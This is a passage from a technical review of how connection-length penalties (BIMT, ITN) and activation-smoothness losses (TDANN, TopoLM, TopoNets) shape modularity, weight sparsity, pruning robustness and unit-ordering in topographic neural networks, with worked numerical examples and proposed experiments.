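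The measure in the last row of the table does not depend on where the units are. The ITN variant also did worse on it than TDANN's network without the smoothness loss, which scored 0.65 to 0.68. Some of the gap must therefore come from what the units respond to rather than from how the length penalty arranges them.

The training task also matters. TDANN learned without category labels, and its face patches disappeared when Margalit and colleagues trained it with labels. The original ITN learned with labels. If the variant also did, the length penalty and sign constraints produced patches under conditions where the smoothness loss, at its usual weight, did not. A fair comparison would require training both models on the same task and tuning both losses the same way.

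### Where BIMT puts units that do similar work

BIMT's modules for simple formulas are easy to check by hand, but the tasks are unlike anything a brain does. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network, in which the units of a layer also connect to each other. The network had 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid and learned 20 tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks shared some steps, so a network could solve them efficiently by reusing groups of units that perform those steps.

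Every connection had an L1 penalty, and connections within the grid had an extra penalty proportional to their length. Because the inputs and outputs had no positions, any spatial order had to come from the connections among the 400 units.

After training, only about 100 units remained important, most of them near the middle of the grid. The researchers sorted these units into functional groups by how much each unit's activity varied during each task. To assess whether members of a group lay close together, they measured the average size of a group on the grid and the share of isolated units, which had no member of their own group among their eight nearest neighbours.

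For comparison, the researchers shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. The network trained with BIMT had fewer isolated units and more compact groups than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with L1 or without a penalty looked no different from theirs. They got similar results when they placed the units on a line and when they used 84 harder tasks.

On the grid with 20 tasks, BIMT achieved lower error than L1 for the same number of active units or the same total wire length. On the line and with 84 tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

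Liu and colleagues call the result anatomical modularity, but neither measure counts connections, and they did not report $Q$. Two networks with the same activity and positions but completely different wiring would get the same scores. The measures show that units with similar roles form patches, which is closer to a functional map than to structural modules. The weights within the grid weakened with distance, so compact groups probably also had strong internal connections. A second peak of fairly strong connections appeared at a distance of about 0.6, and the researchers think these joined different groups.

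This network had no sign constraints, but its result need not contradict ITN because the two studies measure similarity differently. ITN's scores use correlations or preferences, so units that respond in opposite ways count as very different. *Growing Brains* uses the amount of variation, which is the same for an activation and its negative. A length penalty may therefore bring together units that work on the same subtask, while positive weights are needed to make their activations rise and fall together.

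BIMT's swaps and the greater importance of connections within the sheet may also have helped. ITN's designers suggested that a length penalty might be enough for tasks that rely more on such connections.

### Measuring the modules directly

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* does report $Q$ for the weights. Its networks have 128 recurrent units that communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do, and they learn to recognize spoken digits. The researchers compared three versions, training each from 20 random starts:

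- a network without positions, trained with L1
- a network with positions that training could change, also with L1
- the same network with positions, but with each weight's L1 penalty multiplied by the length of the connection

As the penalty grew stronger, $Q$ rose steadily only in the version that penalized connection length. In the other two versions, it peaked at a penalty strength below the maximum. The networks trained with the length penalty also had the most efficient wiring.

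Part of the difference at the strongest penalty may arise because both L1 versions had stopped using their recurrent connections. Removing all of these connections did not lower accuracy, so $Q$ for these two networks describes wiring that no longer mattered to the task. The comparison is fairer at penalties where all three networks still used their recurrent connections.

Another measure, clustering, was higher with plain L1 than with the length-based penalty. Clustering is high when two units that connect to the same unit also connect to each other, forming a triangle. Both measures relate to how tightly a network is grouped, but clustering depends only on triangles, whereas $Q$ compares whole groups. A claim that one penalty makes networks "more clustered" may therefore hold on only one of the two measures.

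These networks also had something like a map. A statistical model could predict a unit's position from its input weights, especially in networks with a strong penalty on connection length. Inputs for similar sound frequencies had their strongest connections to places near each other. But the researchers could not identify what each cluster of units did, and they suspect the task was too simple to require clusters with clearly distinct functions.

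*Paying the price for reach* (2025) reports a similar rise in modularity in recurrent networks as the wiring penalty increased. Connections also became shorter, though a few important long ones survived. Penalty strengths between 0.05 and 0.10 worked best, but networks with 100 or more units reacted differently to strong penalties than networks with 50.

### High modularity from short connections alone

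A network can have a high $Q$ just because its connections are short. Imagine 100 units in a ring, each connected only to its two neighbors by equally strong connections. The ring has no natural boundaries, so any division into groups is arbitrary. But if we cut it into ten segments of ten units, 90 of the 100 connections lie inside a segment. The share expected by chance is 0.1, so $Q$ is 0.8.

This is far higher than the 0.4 for Béna and Goodman's two groups when one in nine of their cross-connections was present. A length penalty tends to make a network more like this ring, so it can raise $Q$ without dividing the task.

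Brain data also suggest that short wiring and modules are less closely linked than they seem. In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov (2016) examined the wiring between brain regions in mice and flies. He generated random networks that matched certain features of a real brain, then measured how well their modules agreed with the real ones. He used normalized mutual information, which is 1 if two divisions into modules are identical and 0 if they are as different as possible.

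| What the generated network had to match | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's actual wiring cost | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Nothing, but with the strongest connections on the shortest routes | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| The total weight inside each module and the total weight of each region's connections | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The networks in the bottom row had information about the real modules, so their result is expected. It is useful mainly for showing how high the score can get, since random networks never match perfectly. The networks with the shortest wiring recovered a good part of the modules. They did best for regions near the edge of the brain, such as the mouse's brainstem and cerebellum, and worst for more central regions whose modules are intertwined.

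But the second row describes networks with unrealistically little wiring. When Rubinov required the same wiring cost as in the real brain, agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.43 in the mouse and from 0.62 to 0.48 in the fly. A brain uses some of its wire for long connections, and where those connections go can't be inferred from the total.

These networks had no task, so they do not show what a length penalty does during training, but they do show that wiring cost determines little of how a network divides into modules. In BIMT, the task loss has to determine the rest, which fits the earlier finding that the networks split differently for different formulas.

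### When modules take on different jobs

Even structural modules may not specialize in different functions. Béna and Goodman built two modules into a network by hand and found that they specialized only weakly until there were very few connections between them. Three tests showed this: reading a digit's identity from one module's activity, disabling a module, and measuring how much a module's activity changed when only one of the digits changed.

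They then varied the task and the architecture to see what encouraged specialization. Specialization was weak when the two digits were usually the same, because a group that recognized one digit had usually identified the other too. It was stronger when one group received digits and the other received letters.

Specialization was much weaker when both groups received both digits than when each received its own. With shared inputs, it appeared mainly when the groups were too small for either to recognize both digits alone. Forcing the output through a narrow layer of five units also increased specialization, perhaps because the groups then had to do more of the processing themselves.

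A length penalty meets one of these conditions by making connections scarce. It does not make the parts of a task separable, and it separates the inputs only if the designer places them apart or training moves them apart. That may be why BIMT gave such clean results on two unrelated formulas with separate inputs, a task that divides more neatly than most real ones.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights into clusters lowered accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. A different method, which made groups of units compete and sent each input to only a few of them, kept accuracy close to normal, and the groups' activity became linked to particular categories of input. Competition for inputs may therefore produce functional specialization more directly than a penalty on connections.

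ITN shows strong specialization without strict separation. The final layer gave most weight to the units that responded most to a domain, with correlations above 0.7, so the wiring corresponded to the functional map. But any group of 102 neighbouring units in the third area had enough information to distinguish categories in all three domains better than chance. Blauch and colleagues describe the model as "highly specialized but not fully modular", partly because disabling units for one domain also harmed the others. They did not base this description on $Q$.

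### The missing experiment

The studies of TDANN, TopoLM, TopoNets and TOPO-OMNI measure the smoothness of preferences, the number of patches or the resemblance to brain data. They do not seem to report the graph modularity of the models' weights, so smoothness losses may also produce structural modules that nobody has noticed.

A loss that correlates nearby activations may also produce structural modules. A patch of units that respond to faces needs information about faces, and the easiest source may be a similar patch in the previous layer. Finzi et al. (2022), in *Topographic DCNNs Trained on a Single Self-Supervised Task Capture the Functional Organization*, found that a loss on local correlations could also produce separate large-scale regions resembling the brain's parallel streams of visual processing. If those regions exchange little information, the network may have structural modules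 as well as a functional map.

A loss on activations can change the structure of the weights, at least when it is designed to separate groups. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks whose units the researchers had assigned to two groups in advance. The loss reduced the information shared between the groups' activities. The groups specialized in function first and in structure later. Without the loss, units responded to a mixture of both parts of the task.

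The order may differ when the constraint is spatial. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, recurrent networks whose units had the positions of real brain regions first developed stable, brain-like wiring and only later became good at predicting brain activity.

A smoothness loss does not require separate groups. It can be very low when preferences change gradually across the whole sheet, and a gradual map has no obvious boundaries between groups. The loss also does not penalize connections between distant patches, so it does not directly push training to remove them.

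Because $Q$ does not depend on positions, a smoothness loss can raise it only by changing the weights.

ITN's architecture would be a good basis for a direct test. Its three areas have connections within each sheet and do not use the shared filters that make a length penalty awkward in convolutional networks. Researchers could give the units the same positions in every version and train the network:

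- without an extra penalty
- with L1
- with the length penalty
- with TDANN's relative smoothness loss

Researchers comparing the two losses would need to train each version of the network with and without the requirement that forward connections be positive. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of that requirement for an effect of the loss. They should also compare networks with similar accuracy and repeat the training from several random initializations.

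Researchers could then measure the smoothness of each network's map, the effect of disabling each module, and $Q$. Since short connections alone can raise $Q$, they should compare it with its value after shuffling weights among connections of similar length. In the ring of 100 equal connections, this shuffling changes nothing, so the high $Q$ would correctly not count as evidence of modules.

Much of what this requires already exists: Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) released *Code for training and evaluating Interactive Topographic Network models*, and Margalit and colleagues published their code and trained networks. A quicker first step would be to calculate $Q$ for TDANNs trained with different weights on the smoothness loss, after converting each shared filter into the individual connections it represents. If $Q$ rose as the maps became smoother, and by more than shorter connections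 could explain, correlated activity would be enough to produce some modular structure. If $Q$ stayed the same, researchers who want modules would have a good reason to penalize the connections themselves.

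## What each loss does to weight sparsity

Networks trained with either loss can lose many of their weights and still work, but for different reasons. A length penalty can push weights to zero during training, so pruning (setting small weights to zero afterwards) removes little that the network needs. A smoothness loss leaves the weights in place but makes units respond similarly, so the network can work without some of those units.

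### When a length penalty produces zeros

Whether a length penalty removes connections depends on how it grows with the weight. Suppose the task loss for one connection is $(w - 0.3)^2/2$, which is lowest at a weight of 0.3, and the length penalty is $0.1\,d\,|w|$. For a positive weight, the total is lowest where

$$w - 0.3 + 0.1\,d = 0$$

The best weight is therefore 0.2 at a length of 1 and 0 at a length of 3 or more, because at those lengths the penalty outweighs any gain on the task.

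If the penalty is $0.1\,d\,w^2$ instead, the best weight is $0.3/(1 + 0.2\,d)$. That gives 0.25 at a length of 1 and about 0.19 at a length of 3, so the longer connection is weaker but not removed. Even at a length of 100, the best weight is 0.014. The slope of a squared penalty approaches zero as the weight does, so near zero it is too small to offset the slope of the task loss.

BIMT's penalty has the first form, so it can produce zeros. The logarithmic penalty that Soligo and colleagues used can too, because its slope does not vanish as the weight approaches zero. ITN's penalty is nearly proportional to $w^2$ for small weights. It also squares the distance, which makes long connections weaker but does not remove them. With the same strength of 0.1, it would reduce the connection of length 3 to about 0.11.

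Some of ITN's zero weights may come from its sign constraints. If a weight of −0.3 would be best for the task but the connection can't be negative, the best permitted weight is 0, however long the connection is.

Even with an absolute-value penalty, ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Each training step has a finite size, so an unneeded weight hovers close to zero, and researchers have to choose a threshold below which they treat a weight as zero.

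### Pruning after training with a length penalty

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on the small problem whose two outputs share the same two products. They trained the network in five ways: with no penalty, L1 alone, L1 and distances, L1 and swaps, and all three (BIMT). They then set each network's smallest weights and constants to zero and measured the loss on test data, repeating this for many thresholds.

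BIMT and L1 with distances gave the best trade-off between test loss and the number of remaining parameters, ahead of L1 alone. Liu and colleagues tested this on one toy problem and showed the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. They left a full study of BIMT as a pruning method for later.

It makes sense that distances helped more than swaps. L1 does not depend on the order of the units, so swaps alone should not affect how many weights the network needs. Distances can break ties between solutions with the same L1 penalty. Suppose two identical units can supply the same signal, one through a connection of length 1 and the other through a connection of length 2. L1 is the same whether one connection has a weight of 1 or both have a weight of 0.5. The length penalty is 1 if the short connection has all the weight and 1.5 if they share it equally, so it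 favors dropping the long one.

A network that has lost its spare weights may tolerate little further damage. In the BIMT network that separates two crescents of points, only six hidden units remained useful. Liu and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and found that losing any one of them could make the network misclassify some points.

Removing all but the strongest 1 percent of connections from the main ITN model barely reduced its performance, even though its length penalty does not produce exact zeros. This result alone does not show how much the penalty contributed, since large networks often have many unnecessary weights.

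The designers also measured the network's wiring by pruning it and averaging the squared length of the surviving connections, regardless of their weights. This average fell as they raised the penalty strength to 0.1, but then levelled off and rose again. The penalty term itself kept falling, by roughly a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in penalty strength. They suggest that very strong penalties may mostly shrink long connections that were already so weak that pruning would have removed them anyway.

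### How a smoothness loss creates redundancy

A smoothness loss makes neighbouring units partly redundant, and it does not charge for having a connection.

A loss that compares weights can create connections that the task does not need. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, penalized the squared difference between the incoming weights of adjacent units. Suppose the task does not need a connection with weight $w$, so its task loss is $w^2/2$, but the neighbouring unit's weight for the same input is 0.5. Adding the penalty $0.1\,(w - 0.5)^2$ moves the best value of $w$ from 0 to 0.083.

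TopoLoss can also favour more connections. If six adjacent units have the weights 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 for some input, and blurring averages them in groups of three as before, the loss is −0.58. If the weights are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 instead, the loss reaches its minimum of −1. The L1 penalty is 3 in both cases, but the second set of weights has three connections instead of one.

Effective dimensionality measures how much the units of a layer overlap. It starts from the independent directions in which the layer's activations vary. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, written $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the penalty strength $\lambda$), and

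$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all the variance lies along one direction, the result is 1. If it is spread equally over ten directions, the result is 10.

For $n$ units with equal variance, this has a simple link to the correlations that a smoothness loss changes:

$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

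Here $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation over all pairs of units. Even modest correlations reduce the result sharply. With 100 units, it is 100 if they are uncorrelated, 20 if every pair has a correlation of 0.2, and 3.9 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

Margalit and colleagues measured effective dimensionality in TDANN from its responses to 10,112 photographs. These are the averages for the layer they compare with higher visual cortex:

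| Training task | No smoothness loss | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (no labels) | 27.8 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| Naming categories | 76.8 | 42.7 | – |

The average in the corresponding part of the human brain was 16.7. The relative loss brought the SimCLR network closer to this figure but went slightly too far. The absolute loss went much further, which fits the earlier finding that it can force correlations too high. The training task mattered at least as much as the smoothness loss, since the network trained to name categories stayed far above the human figure even with the relative loss.

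A smoothness loss also tends to lower accuracy, so the reduced dimensionality might just be a sign of a worse network. Deb and colleagues compared networks trained with different strengths of TopoLoss. Effective dimensionality correlated with map smoothness at −0.85 in image networks and −0.96 in language models. Its correlations with performance, 0.64 and 0.37, were not statistically significant. Smoothness therefore explains the differences better, but accuracy may still play some part in the image networks, since 0.64 is not small and the comparison covers only a handful of networks.

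Weak losses can instead raise effective dimensionality. In the preprint of their study, Truong and Hasson found that effective dimensionality fell as either of their losses became stronger, and fell faster with the loss on weights, but at the weakest setting it was higher than in the ordinary networks. In one of Deb and colleagues' language models, it also rose at the weakest setting and fell at stronger ones.

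Ranka and colleagues used a different measure, the number of directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variance. In an image transformer, this number fell from 166.7 without their loss to 158.3 with a weak version of it and 142.3 with a strong one. Accuracy was about 61 percent both without the loss and with the weak version, and 59.6 percent with the strong one.

Low dimensionality is not evidence of sparse weights, because none of these measures counts weights. For example, a layer could have 100 independent inputs with equal variance and 100 units that sum the inputs they are connected to. If each unit is connected to a different input, 99 percent of the possible weights are zero and the effective dimensionality is 100. If every unit is connected to all the inputs with equal weights, no weight is zero and the effective dimensionality is 1.

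### Pruning after training with a smoothness loss

Deb and colleagues pruned trained TopoNets by setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, removing up to 80 percent of the weights. This is called L1 pruning, but it does not involve training with an L1 penalty. The TopoNets lost less performance than ordinary networks in both sizes of ResNet and in a language model. The paper plots these results but does not list the values.

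Deb and colleagues conclude that TopoNets have sparser weights. They may be right, but redundancy could also make a network robust to pruning. Suppose ten identical units each send a signal to an output through a weight of 0.1. None of these weights is zero, yet the output keeps 80 percent of the signal if pruning removes two of them. If instead one unit sends the signal through a weight of 1 and the other nine weights are zero, the weights are much sparser, but removing the one nonzero weight destroys the signal. Counting the weights close to zero before pruning would help distinguish sparsity from redundancy.

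Their other test, downsampling, directly uses the similarity between neighbours. They laid out a layer's weights on its sheet, shrank the sheet as one would shrink an image, and ran the layer with fewer units. They then enlarged the pattern of outputs back to full size, so that each remaining unit filled in for several neighbours. Shrinking the topographic layers of a language model by 80 percent reduced the whole model by 19 percent, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The models with the smoothest maps lost the least performance. In convolutional networks, the same procedure reduced performance to zero.

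Downsampling saves parameters even if no weight is zero. It works when neighbouring units have similar weights, which TopoLoss encourages. The language model results are therefore good evidence of redundancy, but they do not show that the weights are sparse.

TopoLoss acts on weights, but a loss on activations can also help a network withstand pruning. In *Introducing Topography in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Poli, Dupoux and Riad (2022) gave a position to each channel (the set of units that share one filter). Their loss is like the absolute loss, but squares the gap between each pair's similarity and its closeness score. They measured cosine similarity before applying the nonlinear function.

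Poli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the smoothness loss on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then removed the channels with the smallest weights from each topographic layer, without retraining. Removing 62 percent of the channels in those layers reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 62.0 percent, compared with a drop from 92.45 to 40.6 percent for an ordinary network. They report similar results for two other architectures.

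Their layout encourages redundancy across the whole layer. The grid is only one unit wide, so even channels at opposite corners have a closeness score of about 0.41, and the loss pushes every pair of channels to be fairly similar. Truong and Hasson also attribute the tolerance to redundancy. Of two networks with the same number of units, the one whose units are more strongly correlated has more units it can lose.

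However, a pruning method that scores each unit separately could keep such units even when their neighbours carry almost the same information. Some of these methods remove units that are silent for most inputs or whose activations vary little. In Truong and Hasson's preprint, units trained with the loss on weights were silent least often, and in most settings their activations also varied more than those of units in the other networks.

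### Combining L1 with a smoothness loss

L1 discourages the redundancy that a smoothness loss creates. For example, suppose two units help predict an output. All three have mean 0 and variance 1, and the units' correlations with the output are 0.8 and 0.75. The task loss is half the mean squared error. The table shows the best weights when the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights (L1) or 0.1 times the sum of squared weights (L2).

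| Correlation between the two units | Best weights with L1 | Best weights with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.49 and 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 and 0 | 0.46 and 0.26 |

When the units differ enough, both penalties keep both connections. When the units are nearly the same, L1 drops the slightly worse unit's connection, while L2 keeps both. L1 would favour neither unit if they predicted the output equally well, but trained units will rarely be so evenly matched.

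L1 also penalizes copying a whole unit. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 2, and no bias. It multiplies a positive input by 4. Four copies with all weights equal to 1 produce the same total output. The L1 penalty is 4 for the single unit and 8 for the four copies, but the L2 penalty is 8 in both cases. A length penalty also discourages copies, especially if some of them are far from the units they connect to.

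Poli et al. and Ranka et al. both trained their networks with weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty. In the example, redundancy does not increase that penalty, so their results do not show whether the copies would remain under an L1 penalty.

The outcome should depend on the strengths of the two terms. Copies can reduce the relative smoothness loss by at most 2, but the L1 penalty has no upper limit, so it should outweigh that reduction if it is strong enough.

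Training could satisfy both the correlation loss and the L1 penalty by keeping units with very weak activations. If a unit's incoming weights and bias shrink to a thousandth of their size, its correlations with other units stay the same. If its outgoing weights also fall to zero, the L1 penalty on it is close to zero. The sheet would still look smooth, but many of its units would contribute nothing and pruning would delete them.

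A loss on weights makes this harder, because a faint unit and a strong neighbour have very different weights. The weights can still be sparse under such a loss if the zeros lie together. For six units in a row, the weights 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 have the same L1 penalty, but the sum of squared differences between neighbours is 9 for the first and 45 for the second. Combining L1 with a loss on weights might therefore produce patches of units with zero weights on the same inputs.

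It is unclear whether anyone has trained a network with both L1 and a smoothness loss. An experiment could vary the strengths of the two terms and measure the share of weights near zero, the accuracy after pruning and the smoothness of the map. The experiment would need to measure smoothness again after pruning, on only the remaining units, because faint copies of other units could otherwise make the map look better than it is.

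## How each loss handles the interchangeability of units

In an ordinary network, the order of the units within a layer does not matter. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and note that only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. A length penalty or a smoothness loss breaks this permutation symmetry. Every ordering still gives the same outputs, but some have a lower total loss. Training therefore has to find a good order as well as good weights, and finding the order is much harder with one of these losses than with the other.

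### Which symmetries remain

Both losses use the units' positions only to calculate distances between units, so a layout and its mirror image are equally good. On a square sheet, each layout has eight equivalent versions, counting its four rotations and the mirror image of each.

The smoothness loss scores each sheet separately, so we can flip or rotate one sheet independently of the others. TopoLM has 24 sheets, each with 8 possible orientations, so any layout has 8^24 (about 5 × 10^21) equivalent versions. That is far fewer than the roughly 10^1930 ways to order the 784 units of one sheet.

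With a length penalty, flipping one sheet usually lengthens its connections to the next, so the whole network has to flip together, including its inputs and outputs. If the designer fixes the inputs in place, the whole network usually can't flip either. Liu and colleagues let BIMT rearrange inputs and outputs in most experiments but kept the pixels of the handwritten digits fixed. In the digit network, the rearranging moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike.

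Units that do nothing also remain interchangeable. In the recurrent BIMT network with 400 units, only about 100 mattered after training, and swapping any of the others would have barely changed the loss.

### Why gradient descent cannot swap two units

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes weights in small steps, so it could swap two trained units only by gradually turning each into the other.

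In the first section's example, unit A has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3, while unit B has incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weight −1. Halfway along the straight path between the two orderings of these units, both have incoming weights 1.5 and 0 and outgoing weight 1. This midpoint network ignores the second input, and it outputs 3 when both inputs equal 1, whereas both orderings output 1. The task loss would therefore usually rise along this path, and gradient descent would not follow it because it moves downhill. A curved path might avoid the rise, but gradient descent has no mechanism to search for one.

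Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments suggest that such barriers are common. They trained pairs of networks separately, then tested networks whose weights lay between the two. Reordering one network's units to match the other's made these in-between networks much better in every case they show. For two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the loss no longer rose along the path from one network to the other.

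Gradient descent gets stuck when a unit has learned something useful in the wrong place. This problem should be milder early in training, when the weights are still random and no unit has a function yet, because gradient descent can then give neighbouring units related functions.

### Two different search problems

Suppose we keep all the weights fixed and ask only which unit should go in which slot.

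When the layers next to a feedforward layer are fixed in place, a unit's length penalty in a given slot is the total length of its incoming and outgoing connections, weighted by their strength. This penalty does not depend on the positions of the other units in the layer, because units within the layer are not connected to each other. The layer's length penalty is the sum of its units' penalties in their chosen slots.

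In the two-unit example, A's wiring length is 7 at position 0 and 11 at position 1, while B's is 4 and 5. Both have shorter wiring at position 0, but moving to position 1 would add 4 to A's length and only 1 to B's. The best layout therefore puts A at position 0 and B at position 1, for a total of 12.

This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker one job when we know the cost of every pairing. The Hungarian algorithm solves it in time that grows with the cube of the number of units (*Kissing to Find a Match*, 2023). For 100 units, the cube is a million, while the number of possible orderings is about 10^158. In their analyses of TDANN, Margalit and colleagues used algorithms for this problem to pair units with brain voxels and to pair the two ends of the virtual fibres.

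Under the smoothness loss, the effect of putting a unit in a given slot depends on where the other units are. Suppose units K, L and M fill a row of three slots, and K and L are strongly correlated. With K in the left slot, the loss is 0.5, the lowest of any layout, if L is in the middle, and 2, the highest, if M is.

If the activations stay fixed, reordering the units changes neither the average nor the spread of the correlations and closeness scores. Minimizing the relative smoothness loss then means maximizing

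$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{r_{ij}}{d(\pi(i),\pi(j)) + 1}$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the slot of unit $i$. Each term depends on two choices at once, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann introduced the problem to describe factories that ship goods to each other and have to share out a fixed set of sites. Here the correlations take the place of the shipments.

The quadratic assignment problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of units. Under the same assumption, no algorithm that fast can even guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one, as Sokol, Ćustić and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bilinear Assignment Problem*.

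These results concern the worst case. The correlations in a real network may be easier to arrange, and a designer needs only a good map, not the best possible one. Training can also avoid the search, because gradient descent can make the unit already next to L respond more like L, with no need to move K there.

The smoothness loss poses a harder, quadratic problem because it compares the units with each other while all of them can move, not simply because it uses activations. One of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods also uses activations, to match the units of two networks, but it solves a linear assignment problem for each layer because the reference network's units stay fixed. Arranging a sheet to match a finished map would be linear for the same reason.

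### When short wiring is also hard to find

The length problem becomes quadratic if units in the same layer connect to each other, because rearranging the units can then move both ends of a connection. This applies to ITN's connections within each area and to the recurrent BIMT network.

Feedforward layers are also harder to arrange when their neighbouring layers can move. Sokol and colleagues describe a sorting facility where a company has to assign incoming trucks to one set of doors and outgoing trucks to another. For each pair of incoming and outgoing trucks, the work is the number of items moved between them multiplied by the distance between their doors. If we replace trucks with units, doors with slots and item counts with connection strengths, the total work becomes the length penalty between two layers. Minimizing it is a case of the bilinear assignment problem, which includes the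 quadratic assignment problem and is therefore at least as hard.

One way to find a reasonable layout is to arrange one layer at a time. Ainsworth and colleagues face a similar problem when they match two networks by their weights, which they prove is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. Their algorithm goes through the layers in random order, solves a linear assignment problem for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

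The same approach would work for a length penalty, and the penalty could never rise from one step to the next, but the process can stop too early. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, each with two units at positions 0 and 1. One chain of connections runs from the left input through one unit in each layer to the left output, and another chain does the same on the right. The connections between the hidden layers have strength 3, and the others have strength 1.

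If both hidden layers start in the wrong order, the sideways part of the length penalty is 4. Reordering either layer alone raises it to 8, but reordering both lowers it to 0. An algorithm that changes one layer at a time would leave it at 4.

### BIMT: swapping the weights of important units

BIMT interrupts gradient descent every 200 steps to look for useful swaps:

1. It gives each unit an importance score, the total absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-unit example, A scores 6 and B scores 3.
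2. It picks the highest-scoring units in each layer. Liu and colleagues used the top 6 for the formulas and the top 30 for the digits and several other tasks.
3. For each of these units, it calculates how much a swap with every other unit in the layer would change the length penalty. It makes the swap that lowers the penalty most, if there is one.

BIMT swaps two units by exchanging all their incoming and outgoing weights, while the positions themselves stay fixed. The network's outputs and task loss stay the same, and only the length penalty falls. Starting with the strongest units saves time because they account for most of the weighted connection length. On the small problem with two shared products, a network that Liu and colleagues trained with the length penalty but no swaps still had long connections that BIMT's swaps eliminated.

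Liu and colleagues explain that trying every ordering would be far too expensive. The Hungarian algorithm doesn't need to try them all, though, and for a single feedforward layer it would find the best order given the neighbouring layers. Pairwise swaps can miss that order. Suppose three units take input from positions 0 and 1. P has weights 2 and 2, Q has 1 and 1, and R has 2 and 0. These are the sideways costs of each slot:

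| Unit | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The order P, Q, R has a length penalty of 7. Any single swap also gives 7, so BIMT would leave the units in place, but the order R, P, Q gives 5. This may matter little in practice, because the weights keep changing between rounds of swaps and a useful swap may appear later. For small feedforward networks, it would be easy to replace the swaps with the exact solution and see whether the modules improve.

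Swaps are more restricted in a transformer. Its steps pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through the whole network. Each step adds its output to this list, and each number keeps its position throughout, so if BIMT swaps two units of the stream in one layer, it has to swap them in every layer. Within an attention step, it can swap units only if they belong to the same head (one of several parts that work independently), though it can also swap whole heads. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalization, a standard rescaling of the activations, because it works against sparsity.

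### TDANN: choosing positions before training

Before TDANN's main training, Margalit and colleagues rearranged the units' coordinates instead of their weights. They needed this step because of weight sharing.

Suppose the units for three filters lie in the order 1, 2, 3 at one place on the sheet and in the order 1, 3, 2 at another. A smooth map requires filter 2 to be intermediate between the other two at the first place, and filter 3 to be intermediate at the second. These cannot both be true, because each filter is the same everywhere. Random positions would create a huge number of such conflicts, and training could not resolve them all.

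To limit such conflicts, Margalit and colleagues swapped positions in a trained network based on its responses to gratings (images of regular stripes), then froze the positions, reset the weights and trained again. The swapping is a local search on a quadratic assignment problem. With five million attempted swaps, it should find a good layout, but not necessarily the best one. They chose gratings because waves of activity that resemble edges cross the retina and help to organize the visual system before the animal has seen anything.

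Arranging the units by their responses is useful even though the weights that produced those responses are then erased, because the positions still reflect which units share a filter. Two units with the same filter prefer the same edge angle whatever the filter learns, so keeping them close together helps any later map. The arrangement of different filters may also remain useful if it is consistent across the sheet, because the second training can then give similar features to filters that are neighbours everywhere.

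This may explain why networks trained without the smoothness loss still had much smoother maps of preferred edge angle than a model with random positions and random weights. If the trained networks used the rearranged positions, as seems likely, some of their smoothness came from the positions alone. Training a network with random positions and no smoothness loss would show how much the positions contributed.

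### TopoLM: shuffling coordinates to prevent copying

The residual stream causes a different problem for a smoothness loss. Each step of TopoLM reads the stream and adds 784 numbers to it. Rathi and colleagues calculate the smoothness loss on these numbers before the addition, so a smooth stream does not automatically make the next sheet smooth. But if every sheet has the same layout, a step can easily produce a smooth sheet by outputting a pattern close to the smooth one it just read.

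Rathi and colleagues saw this copying when they used the same layout on every sheet. The same arrangement of verb and noun clusters appeared throughout the network, so the model had in effect learned one map instead of 24.

To prevent this, they randomize the positions by shuffling only the coordinates, leaving the weights and the order of the numbers in the stream unchanged. Shuffling the outputs of one step in a trained model would add that step's results to the wrong numbers in the stream and change what the model computes. Changing the coordinates affects only which pairs of units the smoothness loss treats as close.

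After the shuffle, two units that are neighbours on one sheet have only about a 1 percent chance of being neighbours on another. A pattern that is smooth on the first sheet therefore looks like noise when copied to the second, so each step has to develop its own map. In principle, a step could still learn weights that send every part of the pattern to its new place, but it can no longer reproduce the smooth pattern by passing its input through unchanged.

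Unlike TDANN's positions, TopoLM's are completely random, and Rathi and colleagues do not search for better ones. This works because each output unit has its own weights, so training can adjust its responses to suit whichever neighbours it has.

### Letting units move during training

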